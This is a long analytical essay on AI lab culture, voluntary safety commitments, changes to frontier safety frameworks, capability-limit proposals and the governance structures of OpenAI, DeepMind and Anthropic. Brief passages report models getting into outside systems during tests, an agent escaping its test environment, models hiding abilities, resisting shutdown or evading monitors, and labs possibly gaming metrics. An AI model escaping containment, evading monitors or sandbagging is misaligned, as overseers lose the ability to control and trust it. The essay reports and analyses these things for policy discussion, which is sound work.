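Norbert Wiener, whose work on cybernetics the *Whole Earth Catalog* sold to the communes, is the clearest common source of early internet culture and AI lab culture. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his 1960 warning that, as machines became more efficient, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". The hope in Brautigan's poem and the fear in Yudkowsky's essays both come partly from cybernetics. Where cybernetics is the connection, AI lab culture shares a source with early internet culture rather than descending from it.

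In *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, Sun, a journalist who talks to many people in AI, told Turner in 2025 that believers in AGI often ask her whether a body isn't just a system of information. Turner traced the idea to the cybernetics of the 1940s. He objected, "I cannot download my consciousness fast enough to stop arthritis." He thinks the idea appeals to people who move through the world easily and rarely have to think about their bodies.

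Turner sees one clear continuity with the 1960s, the hope that business and technology can do what politics cannot. He dates the main change to around 2007, when social media began to make enormous sums of money. Founders then came to see profits as proof that they were right and regulators as a hindrance.

Turner was dismissive about AI itself. He called it "a whole lot less important than people think", an extension of search engines, and said "there's a big hustle underway" to make it the centre of public attention. He cited a 1990s article by Rob Kling and Susan Iacono about how a movement forms around each new kind of computing and insists on its importance, and he pointed out that shoe manufacturers weren't shouting about AI. Turner promised to keep his view until AI became much more effective, which it since has. His point about shoe manufacturers has dated too. By 2026, as Qureshi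 describes in another interview with Sun, people with no stake in the industry were campaigning against data centres and voting on them. Turner's view of the promoters' motives has held up better. When Sun said that they believe in AI and also profit from believing in it, Turner agreed that the two were "very hard to disentangle".

### Has the Californian Ideology come back?

In *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (2025), the media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that the ideology Barbrook and Cameron described retreated for some years and returned in 2025. During Donald Trump's first term, technology workers staged walkouts, formed unions and forced their employers to give up contracts for surveillance and immigration enforcement. Later, companies laid off the teams that handled abuse on their platforms, first at Twitter and then almost everywhere else. They also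 embraced military contracts, citing competition from China. Schneider's strongest evidence is that Andreessen told the *New York Times* that the Californian ideology had been "real and correct".

In a 2026 Fortune essay, a writer who worked on a magazine during the first internet boom says that the optimism of that time, with its countercultural tinge, "is quickly fading away" and that powerful right-wing executives despise it. Trump has denounced Anthropic as part of the "radical woke left". Fred Turner also seems to think something has changed. According to New Books Network's *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*, he has since written an essay called "The Texan Ideology".

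Schneider and *Fortune* may be describing different parts of the same change. If the faith in markets has returned without the hippies' idealism, then what has survived isn't quite the Californian Ideology, which needed both.

It is also unclear how many people hold the ideology. Boucher and McAvan call TESCREAL its latest mutation and say that the billionaires express the beliefs of the whole sector. The Stanford scholar Adrian Daub disagrees, arguing in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026) that a small class of very rich men moved right in reaction to pressure from their staff and the MeToo movement, while the technology world as a whole did not. Schneider's account of workers in revolt fits Daub's view better. His evidence also comes mostly from social media companies and investors, so it shows much less about AI labs.

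### How the safety field decides what is true

In the 2024 paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the people most worried about catastrophe from AI. They argue that rationalists, effective altruists and others have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

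It follows an imaginary computer science student to show how these work together. She joins a student society that reads *Superintelligence*, takes its advice to work on AI risk, gets a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Her friends, her employer and her sources of information then all share the same premises. Bankman-Fried's foundation paid for many such projects before his company went bankrupt, and the community continued without him.

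The paper deliberately leaves out other communities. Economists and climate scientists also have prizes, career ladders and shared assumptions, so we can't tell from the paper's description whether AI safety is unusually closed. It does show how a new employee could arrive at a lab already holding the lab's view of what matters.

People in the field give a practical reason for building their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* explains that working outside universities let researchers worried about human extinction escape academia's baggage, though perhaps also some of its strengths. Many of the most important advances in AI were by then happening inside companies. Rationalists describe their project as learning to think more clearly, and see concern about AI as a conclusion they reached by argument. Wiener's warning gives that account some support, because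 he reached a similar conclusion decades before the rationalists.

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, is far more critical of the same community in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that the safety staff are sincere; Jacob Coxon had just left a well-paid job at Anthropic to warn the public. But Karpf thinks rationalists believe they are "more gifted and talented than everyone else" and therefore want the industry to govern itself, or at least to decide the rules that governments adopt.

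The first version of that claim is hard to reconcile with what prominent rationalists say. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky insisted "only law can prevent extinction" after a man who had cited his influence was accused of attacking Altman. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government for help. Karpf's fallback, that they want to write the rules themselves, is more plausible and matches what Ahmed and colleagues describe. People can welcome a law and still think few outsiders are qualified to say what it should cover.

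Karpf goes too far when he agrees with a columnist that rationalism is essentially a cult. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) also uses the word "cult", and describes AGI as a belief in "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" beings. But OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at economically valuable work, which they could do without having any of those traits. *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (Balwit, 2026) reports that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties and that nobody Balwit has met means it literally. Balwit is Amodei's chief of staff, so she has a strong reason to play this down, but members of a cult would not usually joke about their beliefs this way.

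### Safety and ethics staff inside the firms

Staff who share a culture can also disagree, and the ones who worry may not get their way. A group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic. Qureshi writes that people building AI cannot agree on whether humans should stay in control, a much deeper split than any among the staff of Google or Facebook in their early years.

Research on technology firms in general suggests that employees whose job is to raise concerns often struggle to get their work taken up. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who worked on responsible AI. Many said that their employers took up this work only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and that managers did not count it when assessing performance. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, found that ethics workers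 struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their results were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Facebook's staff had faced a similar problem with the feed, where any correction could be blocked if it reduced engagement.

Concern extends beyond specialists. In *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviewed another 21. These concerns ranged from a particular bug to the existence of their whole industry. How practitioners responded depended heavily on whether they could risk losing their jobs or, in some cases, their visas.

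These are small samples of people who chose to talk, mostly from ordinary technology companies. AI labs may treat safety staff better, since their missions give such staff a stronger claim on managers' attention, but the limited evidence from the labs isn't very reassuring. The US State Department commissioned a report on AI employees' views from Gladstone AI, a small company, which wrote it in 2024. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at the leading labs, some of whom worried that commercial incentives were driving decisions about safety. In Overthink's podcast *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, the presenter calls the findings "not particularly positive". Gladstone did not choose its interviewees at random, so the report can't show how common the worry was.

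## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Staff who worry about safety can lose an argument inside a company without outsiders noticing, but outsiders can more easily track whether a company keeps a public promise. Since 2023, AI companies have made many voluntary commitments, meaning public promises about safety or conduct that no law requires them to keep. They have mostly kept the ones that were easy to keep, but have weakened the most demanding one, which was to stop developing a model if they couldn't make it safe.

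Privacy programmes grew when Congress or regulators threatened to act, and declined once the threat passed. If AI companies behave the same way, their promises should have multiplied in 2023 and 2024, when governments were writing new rules, and weakened after January 2025, when President Trump revoked the main American rule.

### Promises and laws side by side

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight commitments at the Biden White House. They agreed to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report security flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. They also agreed to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies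 signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

That seemed likely to happen soon. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that built on the commitments, according to the White House (2024). It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

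At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents went further and each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. A safety framework says which dangerous abilities in a model trigger which precautions. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

| When | Law | Voluntary promises |
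|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2023 | Biden's order makes companies report very large training runs | 15 companies sign the White House commitments; Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks |
| May 2024 | EU governments give final approval to the AI Act | 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments; Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| Sept–Oct 2024 | California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047 | Anthropic makes its framework more flexible |
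| Jan–Apr 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish frameworks; Google drops its weapons pledge; OpenAI loosens its framework |
| Aug–Sept 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin; California enacts a narrower law, SB 53 | Google DeepMind extends its framework |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone |
| May–June 2026 | Trump signs an order on advanced AI; a draft federal bill appears in the House | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let officials test models before release |
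| Aug–Dec 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine model developers; Congress considers stricter bills | Six companies sign the White House Accord and accept its first deadlines |

The two columns move together until the end of 2024, much as they did for privacy, but not after that. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that no company withdrew its 2023 commitments when Trump revoked Biden's order. The number of published frameworks rose in the following weeks because the Seoul deadline fell in February. About ten of the 16 signatories had published one by then. xAI's was only a draft, which the company said it would revise within three months but took six to revise.

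The promises survived partly because the threat of regulation shifted to California and the EU. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on companies whose most capable models pose widespread risks. Lawmakers had begun to enforce documents that companies first wrote voluntarily, which never happened to most privacy programmes. But the California law mostly holds a company to its own framework, which the company can still loosen if it publishes the change and its reasons.

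The law's definition of a frontier model may also be out of date. Like Biden's order, SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed using less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Whether the law covers those models depends on how the state counts later rounds of training.

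### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Later lists of the companies name SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent outside auditor who tests them again, and a board committee that receives all the reports.

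The privacy groups of the 1990s rarely promised this much checking, but the Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article by Duball in a trade publication for privacy professionals, describes the Accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, whereas the Accord states only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

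If the Accord was a response to a political threat, the threat more plausibly came from Congress than from the White House, since Trump had resisted new safety rules. Some members of Congress wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, though none of their bills had become law by early December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also made the embarrassing disclosure that their models had got into outside systems during tests, and the Accord says that companies should ensure their models don't do this. Public anger after an accident could produce such a promise even without the prospect of a law.

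The Accord had no deadlines for two months, until the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. Each company must set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). In January the companies are due to settle standards for their controls and arrange board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines make it easier for the public to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor finds.

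Other arrangements are even harder to check. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their most advanced models for security reviews (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026)). An executive order of 2 June led to a wider voluntary framework for such reviews, which the government kept confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Some details of security tests should stay secret, but the public can't judge whether companies have kept their commitments without knowing what they agreed to.

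### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

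The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI's limits and effects.

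The worst result was for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 23 per cent, but only 17 fits the individual scores. Some zeros are misleading, because a company that mostly uses other firms' models has little to protect, and a company that does protect its weights has good reason not to say how. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they don't make models that produce either.

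The researchers counted missing evidence as failure, although the companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have done more than their scores show. Generous scoring on other points has the opposite effect. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its messaging services hides abuse from investigators.

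The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fit the commitments. If so, the White House had mainly written down what the leading labs were already doing, and a high score would be weak evidence that a company had given anything up to keep a promise.

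Some of the clearest lapses came after the study ended. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called the release experimental and published its safety report weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was honouring them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The wording of the 2023 commitments gave this argument some support, because they covered only models more powerful than existing ones, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI's judgement of which releases counted.

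Two wider indexes also give companies low marks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators of how much developers disclose about building, testing and selling their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from harder questions and the addition of companies that disclose little, such as xAI, so it doesn't mean every developer became more secretive. The researchers found that the big labs clustered in the middle, and suggested that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from being very open. Kevin Klyman worked on both this index and the White House study, so the two aren't fully independent.

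The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, also publishes an index in which a panel of academics and governance specialists grades companies. The panel uses public material and any survey responses the companies send. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that these grades don't certify how safe any model is in use. They reflect what the panel thinks a responsible company should do, which is stricter than what most of the companies promised.

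The panel's account of changes over time is more useful here than its grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The companies' own documents support this, at least for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

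### How the frameworks changed

| Company | First version | Added | Loosened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sept 2023: will pause training if its safety measures fall behind its models | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review (2026) | Excuses itself from securing weights against sophisticated insiders (2025); drops the promise to pause alone (2026) |
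| OpenAI | Dec 2023: will release no model that it rates above "medium" risk once precautions are in place | A watch list of newer dangers, such as models hiding their abilities (2025) | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk; may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: sets "critical capability levels" and plans precautions for each | Recommended security levels (Feb 2025); manipulation and resistance to being shut down (Sept 2025) | Says that its precautions may depend on other developers adopting similar ones |

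Each company revised its framework partly for good reasons. The first versions were guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and some of their tests turned out to be clumsy. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had missed some of its requirements, including one deadline, by three days, and it replaced fixed rules with more general ones. All three companies also expanded their frameworks to cover dangers they had overlooked.

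Some of the changes still look convenient. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, for instance by banning political campaigning with its tools. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two labs had similar evidence but moved in opposite directions, which suggests that companies partly choose which dangers to list.

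The changes that mention rivals matter more. OpenAI said it could lower its requirements in response to a rival, but only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its framework now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and stopping development falls mostly into the second group. It would consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

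That reasoning is coherent, because if one careful company stops while others carry on, less careful ones may build equally dangerous models. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise mattered because stopping would be expensive. Every other lab can give the same excuse. The advertising networks of 1999 had the same free-rider problem. A promise that holds only while competitors behave well needs someone to check on the competitors, and none of the three frameworks provides for that.

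The companies have acted on their frameworks, though. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI took similar steps with an agent that July. Both have also slowed development since weakening their promises. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its test environment. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks in November because it was worried about AI improving itself. These slowdowns are the best evidence against the view that the commitments were only for show. However, both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and OpenAI acted only after the escape.

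Google's change on weapons had less to do with new technical knowledge. In 2018, after staff protested against work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, the company published AI principles that ruled out certain uses, including weapons and surveillance that broke accepted international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said Google would still respect international law and human rights and weigh benefits against risks. Even if they are right about democracies, the change replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a judgement they have to trust Google to make.

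The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gave up earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)). Anthropic kept a narrower promise earlier that year when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

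### A proposal to limit capability

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit shared between companies, which the frameworks lack. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested it first, and a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold.

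The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives the correct piece a probability *p*, its loss on that prediction is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

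Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, which labs seldom share. But the company had suggested more in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, proposed an international body that could inspect systems and require audits, and raised the idea of a cap on yearly growth in capabilities. The Decoder reported at the time that they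 wanted the public to decide the limits democratically.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss alone makes a poor limit. The main problem is reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It can make a model much more capable while barely changing the loss.

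OpenAI's models show that a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A cap between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. And a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

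Alongside loss, he would track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also put outside auditors inside the labs to check the figures on unreleased models. His criticism is persuasive, but his alternatives also have problems, because companies can tune models to do well or badly on almost any test.

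The exchange avoids the vagueness that helped to stall the Do Not Track talks. The two companies disagree publicly about a measure, using figures, and each has given the other something to check. They are still some way from a common limit because each lab calculates loss on its own data and in its own units. Until they agree on a shared test text, other labs cannot interpret OpenAI's figure of 0.88.

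The proposal does less about free riders. OpenAI at least acknowledges the problem, since it wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. But a voluntary agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't bind xAI or a Chinese lab, and if one of those labs crossed the limit, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks would give them a reason to follow. In September Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards between countries, which could cover the other labs, but no government has adopted the limits as law.

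Nobody outside the companies can enforce the proposal either. The auditors that the Accord requires by 31 December could check the figures, and placing them inside the labs, as Kaplan suggests, would give them much better access than TRUSTe had to the websites it certified. But the companies would choose and pay their own auditors, as the websites did with TRUSTe.

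## Can an unusual corporate structure protect a company's mission?

An auditor's findings matter only if someone in the company has the power to act on them. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Most shareholders want profit, so several internet companies and AI labs have tried to give that power to others.

### Founder control at Google and Facebook

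When Google went public in 2004, it sold shares with one vote each, while its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept shares with ten votes each. They still hold just over half the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Facebook, now Meta, used the same arrangement when it went public in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of Meta's votes but only about 13 per cent of its shares.

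Founder control did protect some expensive decisions. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and gave up most of its search business there. In July 2018 Facebook warned investors that growth was slowing and that it would spend more on safety. Its market value fell by about $119 billion in a day, but no investor could remove Zuckerberg.

The structure protected the founders' other decisions just as well. By 2018 Google staff were building a censored search engine for China, which the company dropped after employees and members of Congress protested. When Facebook's researchers wanted to extend their correction to the feed, Zuckerberg was reluctant and nobody could overrule him. In 2019 about 83 per cent of the votes from Facebook's outside shareholders favoured giving every share one vote, but the proposal failed.

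Founder control frees a company from its investors but doesn't give users any more say. If the founder overlooks a harm, nobody else can make the company deal with it.

### Mozilla and Wikimedia

The non-profit Mozilla Foundation wholly owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. The company has no outside shareholders, but it depends heavily on Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025, in the US antitrust case against Google, that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the company's revenue and that Google paid about 85 per cent of that. He said that losing the money could put Firefox out of business. The judge let the payments continue. Also in 2025, Mozilla deleted a promise never to sell users' data, explaining that some laws define a sale very broadly.

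The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is funded mainly by small donations. Volunteers vote on candidates for up to half of its board seats. They can also leave and start their own encyclopedia from the same text, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy it. A group of Spanish-language editors did so in 2002, partly because they feared that Wikipedia's owner at the time would sell advertising, which the site has never carried.

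Wikimedia spends less than $200 million a year, and AI labs need far more. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

### OpenAI

OpenAI also began as a non-profit funded by donations, and its directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the directors realised donations would not pay for their plans, so in 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their money, up to 100 times for the earliest ones, and any further profit would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's directors kept full control. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

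On 17 November 2023 the directors used their control to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Newspapers reported that some directors also thought he was releasing products too fast to be safe. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary by then, but it learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand and had no legal power to stop it. When an executive argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

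Three days later, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and all but one of the previous directors left the board. The directors had the legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its staff.

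Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors endangered investors and also damaged their own mission. They argue that the board lost its most safety-minded members and that some of the most cautious researchers later left to start rival companies. The point about the board is convincing, but the one about researchers is weaker, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI nearly three years before the dismissal and others might have gone anyway. The directors also had an ordinary reason to act if they could not trust what Altman told them. Gioino (2026) notes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors testified this year that he had misled them.

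OpenAI soon changed its structure again because it needed money. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had first proposed making the non-profit a shareholder without control. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can stop a charity from giving away its assets. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge.

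The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Investors' profits no longer have a cap. The two attorneys general accepted this on several conditions:

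- The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

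In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) describes the conversion as the moment when mission authority "yields to capital". That fits the end of the profit cap, but the Foundation does have the power to halt a release, though it is unclear whether anyone would use it. Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board and that almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement before selling shares to the public.

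Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued to enforce its original mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury rejected his case, which Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, describes as a $150 billion lawsuit. Musk had mixed motives, since he runs a rival lab, xAI. It registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024, a few months after he first sued OpenAI. The two attorneys general are now the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the staff or the political strength.

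### DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never said who sat on the board. The founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. In 2021 Parmy Olson of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

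DeepMind's founders were asking for control they had already sold, and they had no charity regulator to support them. Even a written guarantee might not have lasted. Fried and Reiter's main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that independent directors, who picked their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked for two decades. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling ice cream there conflicted with its values.

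Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and the firm lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. It later spun off its ice cream business, and in 2025 the new owner imposed term limits that forced out the chair. The remaining independent directors resigned. These events support Fried's argument that such directors can end up with the opposite of what they wanted, though he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

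### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who could choose a structure from the start, made the company a public benefit corporation but did not think that was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. In 2023 the company therefore created a trust with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the trust's legal advisers, describes how the trust's power would grow from electing one of five directors to electing a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company.

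According to the business ethics scholar Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Kreps's seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties. Fried and Reiter list different people as the trust's choices, but their list also has three without Kreps. So the trust had a majority for about a month, and filling the empty seat was up to the trustees.

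A large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could also change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic has not published the exact majority required. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think it makes Anthropic's structure safer for investors than OpenAI's, because trustees who fear dismissal will avoid extreme decisions. They admit it also makes trustees more likely to do too little.

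Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, adds founder control alongside the trust. The seven founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) notes that any four of the seven can decide how to use the share.

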